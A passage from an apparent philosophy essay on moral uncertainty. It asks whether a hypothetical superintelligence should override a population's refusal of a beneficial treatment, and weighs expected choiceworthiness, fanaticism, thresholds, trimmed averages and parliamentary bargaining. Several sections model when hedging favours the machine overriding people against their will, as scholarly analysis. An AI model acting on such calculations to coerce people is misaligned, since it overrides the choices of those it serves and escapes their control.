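Barrett and Schmidt think this hope fails when people disagree about whether something matters at all. Their example is a meat tax that would greatly reduce animal suffering. Some reasonable people believe that animals have no moral status and would find the tax intolerably moralizing. A government that gives substantial credence to the opposite view would run a small moral risk by imposing the tax and an enormous one by not imposing it. Lowering the bar only postpones the problem, because a government could consider ever stricter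 laws until one failed even a very low bar. The same problem arises with duties to people in other countries and in the far future. In each case, so many beings are involved that theories which count them tend to dominate the calculation.

A defender of the rule could call anyone who denies the moral status of animals unreasonable, but the argument from evidence works only if reasonable people are, roughly, those with a significant chance of being right, and some people who deny that animals have moral status are serious participants in the academic debate. The defender could instead require reasonable people to be uncertain themselves. Farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so someone with a credence of only 0.05 that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, but only if they hedge. Many people seem to act on the theory they find most likely, and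 excluding all of them would leave a "public" made up largely of academic philosophers.

So Barrett and Schmidt weaken the principle instead. They conclude that a government should give public justification substantial weight, but that other considerations can outweigh it when the stakes are high enough. They prefer a version in which the case against enforcing a law grows stronger with the number of reasonable people who object and the strength of their objections.

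### What carries over to a machine

Much of this applies almost unchanged to the refused treatment. Override is coercive, and everyone the machine would force to have the treatment has refused it, so the case is extreme in its number of objectors. The strength of their objections is less clear. If most of them regard compulsory treatment as an outrage, the consideration has its full weight, but if they would complain and then accept it, the bar is low and the treatment might pass. The theory is also easier to apply to a single machine than to a government, because the machine has its own credences. Barrett and Schmidt have to leave open whether a government should use the credences of some individual, a range of rational credences, or some combination of its citizens' beliefs.

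Their counterexamples don't apply to this case, because the only people who lose by refusing the treatment are those who refuse it. The main reason for letting high stakes outweigh public justification is therefore absent. It would apply if the population refused a vaccine that protected other people, or voted to keep factory farms that the machine could close.

Other parts of the argument depend on facts about governments. A government needs people to cooperate, so laws that provoke resistance often fail. A superintelligence might be able to treat everyone without their cooperation, and then resistance would give it no practical reason to hold back, though the objection that this disrespects people would remain. People's objections would also be weaker evidence to a machine that was much better than they were at moral reasoning, but whether any machine is that good is a separate question.

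The reasons for following a rule also change when a superintelligence is making the decision. Part of the case against ever permitting torture is that officials would misjudge the exceptions. A machine that could identify the exceptions reliably would lose little by judging each case separately. But its builders might be unable to check that it was reliable, so a rule against overriding competent people could still seem the better choice to them.

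### Theories on which helping is optional

So far the welfare view has required the machine to do whatever makes people happiest. Many people think morality is less demanding, and that helping others is often good without being obligatory. Suppose the machine's welfare view is like this, so that treating the population would be admirable but not required. Then every view in the table permits Defer, and the preference view and the rights view forbid Override. Deferring looks like the safe act, since the machine can be certain that it isn't wrong.

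Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, explain why this kind of reasoning is attractive. In one example, a woman named Sue is deciding whether to end a pregnancy. She is sure that continuing it is permissible, and she gives some credence to the view that ending it would be as wrong as murder. They find it hard to deny that, given these beliefs, she should continue the pregnancy. Since no theory forbids that option, nothing seems to be lost by choosing it.

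They nevertheless reject the principle that an agent must choose a certainly permissible option whenever there is one. Suppose Sue has just received $30,000. She is 99 per cent confident that she may do as she likes with it, and gives 1 per cent credence to Peter Singer's view that she must give it all to fight poverty. She thinks that keeping the money would be only a minor wrong even if Singer is right. Giving everything away is the only act that both views permit, so the principle would require it to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a minor wrong. The principle can even require something that every theory leaves optional. If two theories each count a different one of a person's two ordinary options as slightly wrong, and both permit suicide because they give weight to control over one's own life, then suicide is the only certainly permissible act.

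Barry and Tomlin suggest that the principle seems plausible in the pregnancy case because there are only two options and the possible wrong is so grave. The refused treatment case has neither feature, since Advise is an option between the extremes and the gravity of overriding a refusal is exactly what k is supposed to measure.

They argue that the principle fails because it assesses options one at a time. On some theories, it matters how much choice morality leaves a person, so an act can be permissible even though making it compulsory would be seriously objectionable. They propose scoring whole sets of options instead. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 0.4, permits only A and treats B as a minor wrong (−1) and C as a serious one (−20). Another, with a credence of 0.6, permits all three but penalises narrow sets, giving −10 to a set containing only A, −2 to A and B together, and 0 to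 the full set. Each theory's score for a set is the average score of its members plus any penalty for the set as a whole. The expected scores are then −6 for A alone, −2.8 for the full set, and −1.4 for A and B together. A and B together score highest, so the agent may choose either, although only A is certain to be permissible.

### Whether the option not to help belongs to a machine

Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, object that MEC almost never leaves an agent free to choose. Unless two options tie, it requires one of them, however confident the agent is that morality permits both. They propose distinguishing a reason's requiring strength, which is how much it does to make an option obligatory, from its justifying strength, which is how much it does to make the option permissible. An option is then permissible if the reasons for it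 have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons for any alternative have requiring strength.

In their main example, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless a bystander puts her legs in its way. The reasons to rescue them have a justifying strength and a requiring strength of 5. On a view they take from the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, the bystander's right over her own body gives her reasons to hold back, with a justifying strength of 10 but a requiring strength of only ½, so she may do either. On Singer's view, both strengths of her reasons to hold back are ½, so she must rescue the five. If she divides her credence equally between the two views, the average justifying strength of holding back is 5.25, just above the requiring strength of rescue, so she may still do either. If there are eight strangers, the requiring strength of rescue rises to 8, and she must rescue them.

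Kaczmarek and Lloyd use this rule, which they call Expected Balance of Reasons, against an argument by Christian Tarsney. Tarsney imagines a choice between spending $500 on a television and giving it to charity. Giving is either obligatory or better than duty requires, while buying the television is either forbidden or merely permissible, so it seems that an uncertain person ought to give. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that a theory on which giving is optional may supply strong justifying reasons for buying the television, in which case either choice may be appropriate. Tarsney's argument has the same form as the argument for deference, but it favours helping. If no theory forbade a way of helping people, uncertainty about the duty to help would favour helping them that way. Optional beneficence favours Defer over Override only because some theories forbid Override.

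It is also doubtful whether a machine is permitted not to help. The bystander may hold back because the legs she would lose are hers, and Sue may keep some of her money because she has her own life to lead. The machine might not have to give up anything it values to treat the population. If so, it lacks the usual justification for doing less than the best, and a theory that requires little of people could require much more of the machine. The patients' refusal might still permit the machine to withhold treatment, even though treatment would do so much good. But the argument would then rest on the patients' autonomy, and the claim that helping is optional would add little to it.

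Expected Balance of Reasons would also be a risky rule for a machine to follow. Kaczmarek and Lloyd admit that it can be too permissive. In one of their cases, there are strong reasons against an act under both of an agent's theories, but the act also has a justifying strength of 100,000 under one of them, in which the agent has a credence of 0.1 per cent. The act's average justifying strength is therefore 100, which is enough to make it appropriate when the requiring strength of the alternative is only 10. They add that the act would still be much worse than the alternative. A machine with a tiny credence in a theory that gave it broad permission to manage people's lives could find Override appropriate for the same reason.

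### The price of autonomy

How much protection the asymmetry gives to people's choices depends on what the machine could gain by overriding them. Let g be the number of welfare units that Override gains on the welfare view, which the table puts at 20. Keeping everything else in the table the same, Defer has a higher total than Override when

0.45g < 2 + 3.5k

Dividing by 0.45 gives the largest benefit that people can refuse before the machine prefers to override them. When k is 1, the machine chooses Defer if g is below 12.2; when k is 3, the limit rises to 27.8. These limits can be read as the value the machine places on autonomy, in welfare units. The preference view contributes 4.4 units whatever the value of k, and each unit of k adds about 7.8.

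The loss also depends on the machine's credences. The last column of the table below shows the result if its credence in the rights view falls to 0.10 and its credence in the welfare view rises to 0.70, while its credence in the preference view stays at 0.20. All figures are illustrative.

| k | Price with a credence of 0.35 in the rights view | Price with a credence of 0.10 in the rights view |
|---|---|---|
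| 1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 17.1 |

Hedging therefore protects people from a machine that would override them for a modest benefit, but it doesn't give them a veto, because a large enough benefit would outweigh k, however high k is. They would have a veto only if an override were infinitely bad on the rights view. The machine would then have to follow that view however small its credence in it, which is an extreme form of fanaticism.

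Treating more people does not necessarily make Override more attractive. If the population doubles, the total benefit doubles, but so does the number of refusals that the machine would override. As long as the rights view counts each overridden refusal as a separate wrong, and the preference view counts each person's frustrated preferences, the balance does not change. The tax on meat is different, because the number of animals can grow without more people having to pay. A larger benefit for each person who refuses treatment would make Override more attractive.

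### MacAskill's warning about quick conclusions

In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill accepts that moral uncertainty has far-reaching practical implications, but argues that philosophers have drawn them too simply. One problem is that moral issues interact. If we consider only one issue, such as the value of autonomy, all the weight may be on one side, but another issue raised by the same choice may add weight to the other.

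Suppose the treatment would also let many people have children they could not otherwise have had. Some theories hold that additional happy lives make the world better. If the machine has any credence in these theories, they add to Override's total, and it must count them even though the question was about autonomy. They might also conflict with other views about population in which it has some credence. The verdict depends on all these views together, so an asymmetry about one of them cannot settle it.

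MacAskill's other reason is that an agent can often reasonably choose between several intertheoretic comparisons. If 1 and 3 are both defensible values for k, then hedging favours deference only if k is set to 3. The machine can learn from the asymmetry argument that k is not negative, but it needs to know much more than that to determine whether hedging favours deference.

### Justifying a calculation to the people it affects

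van de Poel raises a different kind of doubt, about whether MEC is suitable at all for decisions that impose risks on others. He thinks such decisions must be justifiable at least in a weak sense. The decision-maker must be able to state the moral reasons for a decision and explain why, on balance, they seem to support it. It doesn't have to be the right decision, since nobody can guarantee that under uncertainty.

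Van de Poel's example is a government considering a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. With his illustrative scores, a full lockdown has an expected choiceworthiness of 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown have 26 each. If citizens ask the government why it has confined them to their homes, it can show them the calculation. He finds this answer technocratic and unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain how the reasons behind the three theories combine into a reason for the decision.

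He considers the reply that people accept procedural justifications elsewhere, as when they accept the result of a vote. He answers that a vote has democratic legitimacy, which a calculation from one decision-maker's credences lacks. He is also not persuaded that MEC makes up for this by reaching the right decision more often, since critics dispute whether it does.

The objection seems partly too strong, because the government could give moral reasons for a lockdown. It could say that the lockdown protects the people most at risk, that it gave this protection great weight, and that it took the loss of liberty seriously but was less confident of the theory that condemns it. The calculation records how much each of these reasons counted. The government would find it harder to explain why the numbers are what they are. A machine that would defer if k were 2.1 but overrides because k is 1.9 owes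 the people affected an explanation of why k has that value, and it may not have one.

van de Poel finds fault with the alternatives too. Choosing the option whose worst assessment by any theory is least bad, for example, would mean no lockdown in his case, on the strength of the libertarian theory alone, because that rule ignores credences. He favours a coherentist approach, in which the decision-maker looks for a set of principles and particular judgements that support one another and treats moral uncertainty as one consideration among others. This might produce better explanations, but it would give the builders of a machine less to check than a formula does.

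Override is harder to justify to the people affected than Defer. A machine that defers can tell people that it left them alone because they refused, while one that treats them has to say that it saw a 35 per cent chance that it was violating their rights and went ahead because the expected total was higher. If it matters morally that people can receive an explanation they could accept, this is a further reason to defer. But the rights view and the arguments of public reason liberals may already supply much the same reason, and a machine that has counted it there should not count it again.

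## The case that hedging favours overriding when the stakes are high

Under MEC, a large enough benefit outweighs people's refusal at any finite value of k. The case for intervention is that a superintelligence's decisions would often involve benefits that large. They may affect enormous numbers of people and animals, now and in the future, and on theories that add up welfare, the stakes grow with the number affected. The machine could then have most of its credence in theories that forbid overriding people and still find that overriding them has the highest expected choiceworthiness.

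### Choices that affect other people

In the refused treatment case, the size of the population makes no difference, because every extra patient brings an extra refusal. It is different when a choice affects people who did not make it. Suppose that the illness is infectious and that each refusal costs other people h welfare units in total. If the other figures stay the same, Defer has a higher total than Override only when

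2 + 3.5k > 0.45 × (20 + h)

The table shows how high k must be for the machine to defer. All figures are illustrative.

| Cost to others of each refusal (h) | k must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 130.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,287.7 |

These figures probably understate the case for Override. The people at risk of infection presumably want protection, and on the preference view their wishes count too. The rights-based objection may also be weaker, since forcing treatment on an infectious person might not be wrong at all if the rights view includes Mill's exception for preventing harm to others.

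Some choices affect others without harming them. Suppose a population votes against a project that would have allowed many more people to live in the future. Mill's exception doesn't clearly apply, since people who never exist are arguably not harmed, so the rights view still opposes an override. Suppose also that the machine has credence 0.95 in the rights view and 0.05 in a theory that counts each future life as one welfare unit. On the rights view, overriding one voter is 10k worse than deferring, so MEC favours Override once there are more than 190k future people for each voter. When k is 3, that is 570 people per voter, and a decision about the long-term future of humanity could easily involve more.

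Barrett and Schmidt made their exception for high stakes because of cases like these. A credence of 0.05 is low but not tiny, and most people would take precautions against a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. It is harder to accept that a theory the machine considers almost certainly false should determine what it does.

### How a tiny credence can decide the case

Return to the original case, in which refusing the treatment affects only the people who refuse it, and add a fourth theory with a credence of 0.001 that puts Override ahead of Defer by 1,000,000 units. It might count the lives of all the descendants the patients would have if they were healthier. Ignoring the small change in the other credences,

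EC(Override) = 9 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,009

EC(Defer) = 2 + 3.5k

Defer now requires k to be above about 288, up from 2. The fourth theory supplies 1,000 of Override's 1,009 units, even though the machine gives it only a 0.1 per cent chance of being true.

This is fanaticism, called swamping when the stakes are large but finite. It comes from the same feature of MEC that makes hedging attractive. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares sensitivity to stakes with wearing a seat belt, which is sensible because a crash, though unlikely, would be so bad. A rule that gives weight to unlikely disasters will also give weight to a very unlikely theory if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

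The same credence can force the machine to defer. Suppose that on the fourth theory, putting medicine into an unwilling body is a desecration, and Defer is ahead by 1,000,000 units. Then Defer wins for any positive k, and to change the result the treatment would have to be worth more than 2,200 units on the welfare view, instead of 20. If the machine gives the first version of the theory a credence of 0.001 and the second 0.0011, the two together put Defer ahead by 100 units, which is enough to decide the case when k is 1. The decision then depends on a difference of 0.0001 between two credences, and it is hard to see how even a superintelligence could justify such precision.

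So fanaticism does not favour intervention by itself. Someone who uses it to argue for Override has to show that the theories with enormous stakes mostly support overriding people. Population size gives some support for this, because the number of future beneficiaries can grow without the machine overriding more people. But some theories prohibit overriding people absolutely, and one way of representing them gives them infinite stakes.

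### Absolute prohibitions

MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolutist view, on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. The natural way to represent the absolutist view is to give lying a value of minus infinity. Any positive fraction of an infinite quantity is infinite, so the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, even if Doug's credence in absolutism is only one in a trillion. Under MEC, he should therefore let ten people die because of a view he is almost certain is false.

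Any credence in an absolute right to refuse treatment would likewise rule out Override, and perhaps Advise too, since there is some chance that urging people to accept treatment is coercion. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, uses the term "Pascalian paralysis" for this problem, in which an act that is almost certainly permissible gets the same expected value as one that is certainly forbidden.

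The problem is worse when there are infinities on both sides. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, so telling the truth has an expected value of minus infinity too. For any option, there is some theory on which it is infinitely right and another on which it is infinitely wrong, and neither deserves a credence of exactly zero. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. It can't be zero, because adding 1 to infinity leaves it unchanged, so the same difference would also have to equal 1. As MacAskill and colleagues put it, this "simply breaks MEC", because the rule can no longer rank any option above another.

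They suggest two solutions. One is to treat absolutist theories as only ranking the options. The machine would then include them using the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points for its place in each theory's ranking. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0 points, an absolutist theory with a credence of 0.001 could change an option's score by at most 0.002.

The theories can also be compared by changing what they have in common. If utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the value of saving a life, then lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist view. If they agree about how bad lying is, saving a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view, and saving the ten lives is worth infinitely more on the utilitarian view than on the absolutist one. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more intuitive but think Doug should give some credence to both. In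 their example, he should lie under MEC as long as his credence in utilitarianism on the second comparison is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

This gives the right answer about Doug, but it counters one form of fanaticism with another. The infinite stakes are now on the utilitarian side, so a small credence in one way of comparing the theories decides the case. A machine that reasoned this way about the refused treatment could override people for a trivial benefit, because on the second comparison any benefit would outweigh a right.

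### Whether fanaticism refutes MEC

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Szabo, Such and colleagues argue that fanaticism makes MEC unsuitable for machines. In their example, a robot helping firefighters can enter a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or break down a door on the left, behind which there is a 50 per cent chance of finding four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, under which going left is worth −1 and going right −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory with an absolute duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, under which going left is worth −10,000 and going right −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

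The robot's credences reflect how many of the people it serves accept each theory. Szabo and colleagues object that a theory almost nobody accepts can therefore dictate what the robot does. This defeats the purpose of considering several moral views, and they doubt that people would trust such a machine. The objection seems even stronger for a superintelligence that could impose medical treatment on a whole population because of a theory with a credence of one in a thousand.

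MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is not specific to moral uncertainty. Even a person certain of his moral views should give some probability to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and if he maximizes expected value, this possibility will determine how he lives. They think nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution, and that whatever works best for uncertainty about the facts will probably work best for moral uncertainty too.

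The reply shows that fanaticism gives no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. But it doesn't make MEC safer to build into a machine, and it could equally lead us to reject expected value in both cases. Moral fanaticism may also be harder to control. Evidence can sometimes lower a person's credence in a promised reward as the reward grows, but no experiment tests how much is at stake on a moral theory.

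A better defence of MEC is that the alternatives to fanaticism are also bad. Nick Beckstead developed this idea in a manuscript, *Recklessness, Timidity and Fanaticism*. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), which he wrote with Teruji Thomas, argues that every theory about the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. A timid theory recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

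A chain of swaps shows why it is hard to avoid all three. Suppose the machine can produce a large benefit for certain, but can swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of a benefit a thousand times larger. Refusing would seem timid. The machine can then swap this gamble for a slightly lower chance of a benefit a thousand times larger again, and so on. After about 6,900 swaps, it has given up a certain benefit for a one in a thousand chance of an unimaginably large one. If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain benefit, which is a reckless conclusion. To avoid it, the machine must reject transitivity or refuse one of the swaps, however much larger the next benefit is.

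Moral uncertainty produces the same chain if the probabilities are credences in theories, each slightly less plausible than the last but with far more at stake. Giving up transitivity would expose the machine to something like the value pumps that affect My Favourite Option, so in practice the choice is between recklessness and timidity. Critics who reject MEC because its verdicts about tiny credences are hard to believe therefore also have to defend the timidity of their alternative. This doesn't show that MEC is correct.

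### Ignoring small credences and limiting values

MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Jacob Ross the proposal that a rational agent would give fanatical theories zero or infinitesimal credence. They reject it as overconfident. An agent with zero credence in absolutism is certain that no evidence could change its mind, but it should move somewhat towards absolutism if all its intellectual peers became absolutists after long reflection. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists, at least on some interpretations, which is already some evidence for absolutism.

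The machine could instead keep its small credences but ignore any below a threshold when it makes decisions. If the threshold were 0.002, the fourth theory would have no effect, and the machine would defer whenever k was above 2. If the threshold were 0.0005, the theory would have its full effect, and the machine would defer only when k was above 288. A tiny change in credence around the threshold would matter more than any change in the stakes, which is a form of timidity. The result would also depend on how the machine counts theories, as it does under My Favourite Theory. With a threshold of 0.002, the machine would consider a view with a credence of 0.004, but if it divided that view into four versions with credences of 0.001 each, it would ignore all of them.

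Another proposal is to limit how much value a theory can assign. If no theory could put one option ahead of another by more than 1,000 units, the fourth theory would add only 1 unit to Override's total, and Defer would win when k was above about 2.3. With a limit of 10,000, k would have to be above about 4.9. The result depends on the limit, and any particular limit is hard to justify. A limit also changes the theories, since on an ordinary theory of total welfare the millionth life matters as much as the first.

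MacAskill and colleagues describe limits of this kind as the standard response to fanaticism, but think they have severe problems. If total value has an upper limit, how much a new benefit counts depends on how much good there has already been. After a long and happy history, total value might be so close to the limit that saving a million people would count for almost nothing. Whether a machine should override anyone could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

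An agent averse to moral risk could also use maximin, which van de Poel criticised for considering only each option's worst assessment and ignoring credences. But maximin doesn't prevent fanaticism. Suppose the fourth theory gives Override 0 and Defer −1,000,000. Under maximin, the machine should then override people, however small its credence in the theory. If the theory instead gave Override 1,000,000 and Defer 0, both options would have a worst score of 0 and would tie under maximin, even though the difference between them is the same.

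### Tarsney's threshold for deontologists

Tarsney proposes a weaker rule than maximizing expected value, for agents who believe in moral constraints but aren't sure when they apply. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Under this rule, agents should never choose an option that another one dominates.

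In one of his examples, someone has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Apart from any promise, going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise has infinite value and breaking one has infinite disvalue. If the chance that he promised is 0.5, painting dominates the game, because each has a 50 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting does better at other levels. If the chance is 0.49, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, against 49 per cent for painting, so neither dominates and the rule allows him to go.

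Tarsney points out that the values needn't be infinite. If keeping the promise is worth 9,001 and breaking it −9,001, the verdicts are the same, because stochastic dominance depends only on the order of the values. The method therefore works whether someone thinks constraints are absolute or merely very strong. With this method, a tiny chance of breaking a promise no longer prevents someone from acting.

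In the refused treatment case, suppose that on the rights view Defer has infinite value and Override has infinite disvalue. This view has a credence of 0.35 in the table, so Defer has a 35 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, while Override has a 45 per cent chance. Neither option dominates, so the machine may choose either. If it moved 0.05 of its credence from the welfare view to the rights view, each option would have a 40 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, and Defer would dominate. The rights view therefore determines the choice at a credence of 0.40, but not at 0.001.

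The rule often gives no guidance, and it is lenient about serious wrongs. Tarsney admits that it seems wrong for a judge to ignore the constraint against punishing the innocent because the chance of violating it is 0.49 rather than 0.51. He says there may be stricter requirements on other grounds. But if the acceptable risk depends on how serious the possible wrong is, the theory starts to resemble expected value again.

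A threshold for acceptable risk also creates a problem when risks add up. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers, each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and someone who can shoot them. He may shoot a malicious skier but not an innocent one. The chance that each skier is innocent could be low enough to permit shooting him, while the chance that at least one is innocent is too high to permit shooting both. A machine making millions of decisions would face this problem constantly. If overriding each patient carried an independent 10 per cent risk of violating his rights, perhaps because the machine was unsure he was competent, overriding ten patients would carry a 65 per cent risk of violating at least one patient's rights.

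Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest setting the threshold separately for each person with rights, arguing that nobody can complain about a risk to someone else. Uncertainty about the rights view doesn't accumulate across patients, because the view is either true for every patient or true for none. With a credence of 0.35 in the view, the chance of violating rights is 35 per cent whether the machine treats one person or everyone.

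### Trimmed averages and medians

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for MEC and prove how far each avoids fanaticism. They call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, adding some theories with no more than that total credence can dictate how the rule ranks the options. They prove that MEC and maximin are both fanatical at every level, however small.

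Their first replacement is a trimmed average. For each option, the machine sorts the theories' assessments from lowest to highest, drops a fixed amount of credence from each end, and averages the rest. A rule that trims 10 per cent from each end is fanatical only at levels above 10 per cent. Under this rule, the firefighting robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. In the refused treatment case, the machine ignores the fourth theory, and k again only has to be above 2 for Defer to beat Override.

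Trimming doesn't remove the case for intervention when a refusal harms other people. If each refusal does 1,000 units of harm to others, the high stakes come from the welfare view, which has a credence of 0.45. The machine doesn't drop a view that credible, so k still has to be above about 131. A critic of fanaticism can therefore accept that a machine should sometimes override people when a lot is at stake for others.

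The other replacement chooses the option with the highest median assessment, the one with no more than half the credence below it and no more than half above it. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical at any level below 50 per cent. But if one theory has more than half the credence, the rule ignores all the others, whatever the stakes. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too serious a drawback and suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably best.

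The median has a stranger defect in the refused treatment case, where giving more weight to the rights view moves the machine away from the option that view ranks first. When k is 1, the medians are 10 for Defer, 9 for Advise and 0 for Override, so the machine defers. Raising k to 3 increases the median for Advise to 14 and leaves the others unchanged, so the machine chooses Advise.

The rule also needs more information than MEC, which compares only differences. Adding 50 to every entry on the welfare view would switch the highest median with k at 3 from Advise to Defer, so the machine has to compare how good options are in absolute terms on different theories. Szabo and colleagues assume that such comparisons are possible. That assumption may be reasonable for a theorem, but it makes the rule harder to apply to theories as different as the welfare view and the rights view.

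### Replacing the theories' stakes with the agent's own desires

Makins argues that an agent should ask how much it would want each option if a given theory were true, then average the answers, weighted by its credence in each theory. MEC mistakenly takes its numbers directly from the theories. Most people care about other things besides morality, so someone could suppose that a theory with enormous stakes is true and still not want to follow it a million times more than any other. Makins thinks this is compatible with instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their ends, not which ends they have. Stakes still matter under this approach, since people usually want to avoid a grave wrong more than a minor one.

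An agent with sufficiently extreme desires would still be open to swamping. Makins doesn't find this troubling, because if someone cares that much, it is unclear why the possibility shouldn't weigh heavily in their decisions. He is more concerned that MEC leaves any agent open to swamping if they have some credence in a theory with high enough stakes.

His proposal is harder to apply to a superintelligence, because its builders have to decide what it will want. If they want it to be as benevolent as possible, they might make it care about each theory's recommendations in exact proportion to the stakes under that theory, and then swamping returns in full. If they make it care less than that about theories with enormous stakes, they are in effect putting a limit on value, and they have to justify where they set it.

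## Compromise by parliament and bargaining between theories

Thresholds, limits and trimmed averages are meant to stop one theory from dominating a weighted sum. Another approach is to drop the sum, set each theory's influence by its credence alone, and look for an option that advocates of the different theories could agree on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched such a method, which he was developing with Toby Ord, in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009).

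In the moral parliament model, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. Delegates for an unlikely theory can still get their way on the issues they care about most by giving up influence on other issues. In Nick Bostrom's example, someone with a credence of 10 per cent in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism might donate part of his income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom said the model was a metaphor, was probably not literally correct and left a good deal undetermined.

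*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies the procedure in more detail. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates in Bostrom's earlier sketch also vote under this false belief.

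The delegates' false belief that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome gives them a reason to compromise. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, any group with more than half the seats could ignore everyone else. In a lottery, every vote changes the chances, so even a large majority gains by bargaining with a small minority. But a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported, so Newberry and Ord choose the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary and know only what we stipulate.

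In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. In her parliament, 40 delegates think that only human welfare matters and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not clams and favour the linguine, 10 count all animals and favour the curry, and 20 think only that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory leads to the pie and My Favourite Option to the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly objects to.

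### The refused treatment in parliament

A parliament of 100 would have 45 delegates for the welfare view, 20 for the preference view and 35 for the rights view. If Override and Defer are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade, and Defer wins by 55 votes to 45. My Favourite Option gives the same result.

The option to Advise changes the negotiation. If all delegates vote for their favourite options, they expect a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of Override and a 55 per cent chance of Defer. The table compares the expected value of that lottery with the value of Advise. All figures are illustrative.

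| Delegates for | Lottery | Advise | Gain from Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Preference view | 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Rights view | 5.5k | 9k | 3.5k |

Every delegate does better with Advise than with the lottery, so they all have reason to agree to vote for it. The value of k doesn't affect this, because it multiplies the rights view's scores for both options. The result also holds for any credence in the welfare view between 0.2 and 0.7.

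The agreement depends on the delegates keeping their word. If everyone else votes for Advise, the delegates for the welfare view can raise their expected value from 14 to 16.7 by voting for Override instead. The other two groups would also gain by switching to Defer. If all three groups broke their promises, the votes would again be 55 to 45 and the machine would defer, although every delegate had preferred Advise to the lottery they expected. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals, and presumably we can stipulate that the deals are binding.

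### Whether MEC misses compromises

Newberry and Ord argue that MEC rarely chooses compromise options. Suppose one theory rates A highly and B as barely acceptable, and another does the reverse. We can plot the options on a graph with one theory's choiceworthiness on each axis. Options that tie under MEC lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate. MEC never chooses a compromise that lies below the line joining A and B, because either A or B always has a higher expected choiceworthiness. It chooses a compromise above that line only for a limited range of slopes.

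That range is narrower when the compromise is worse. In the refused treatment case, MEC favours Advise for any k between about 0.35 and 16.9. If Advise scored only 11, 6 and 6k on the three views, MEC would favour it only for k between about 1.4 and 3.0. Every delegate would still prefer this weaker version of Advise to the lottery, whatever the value of k.

The parliament is no better than MEC at finding compromises below the line. The lottery the delegates expect lies on the line, so any option below the line is worse than the lottery for at least one side. That side would refuse the deal if it valued gambles by their expected value. Newberry and Ord's argument therefore works best for options that are moderately good by every theory. It also assumes that the decision should not depend on k. If k were 1,000, MEC would favour Defer because so much would be at stake on the rights view, while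 the parliament would still choose Advise.

Newberry and Ord point out that other methods amount to parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory gives all the power to the largest party, My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting without deals, and under MEC each delegate scores every option. The results therefore depend heavily on the rules, and Newberry and Ord admit that finding the right ones might be as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

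### Bargaining over gains

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) avoids the question of voting rules by modelling only the bargaining. It applies a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between people, with moral theories in place of the people. The model needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. In the talk slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves takes this to be a lottery in which each act's probability equals the agent's credence that it is best. In the refused treatment case, this is the lottery the delegates expected, with a 0.45 chance of Override and a 0.55 chance of Defer.

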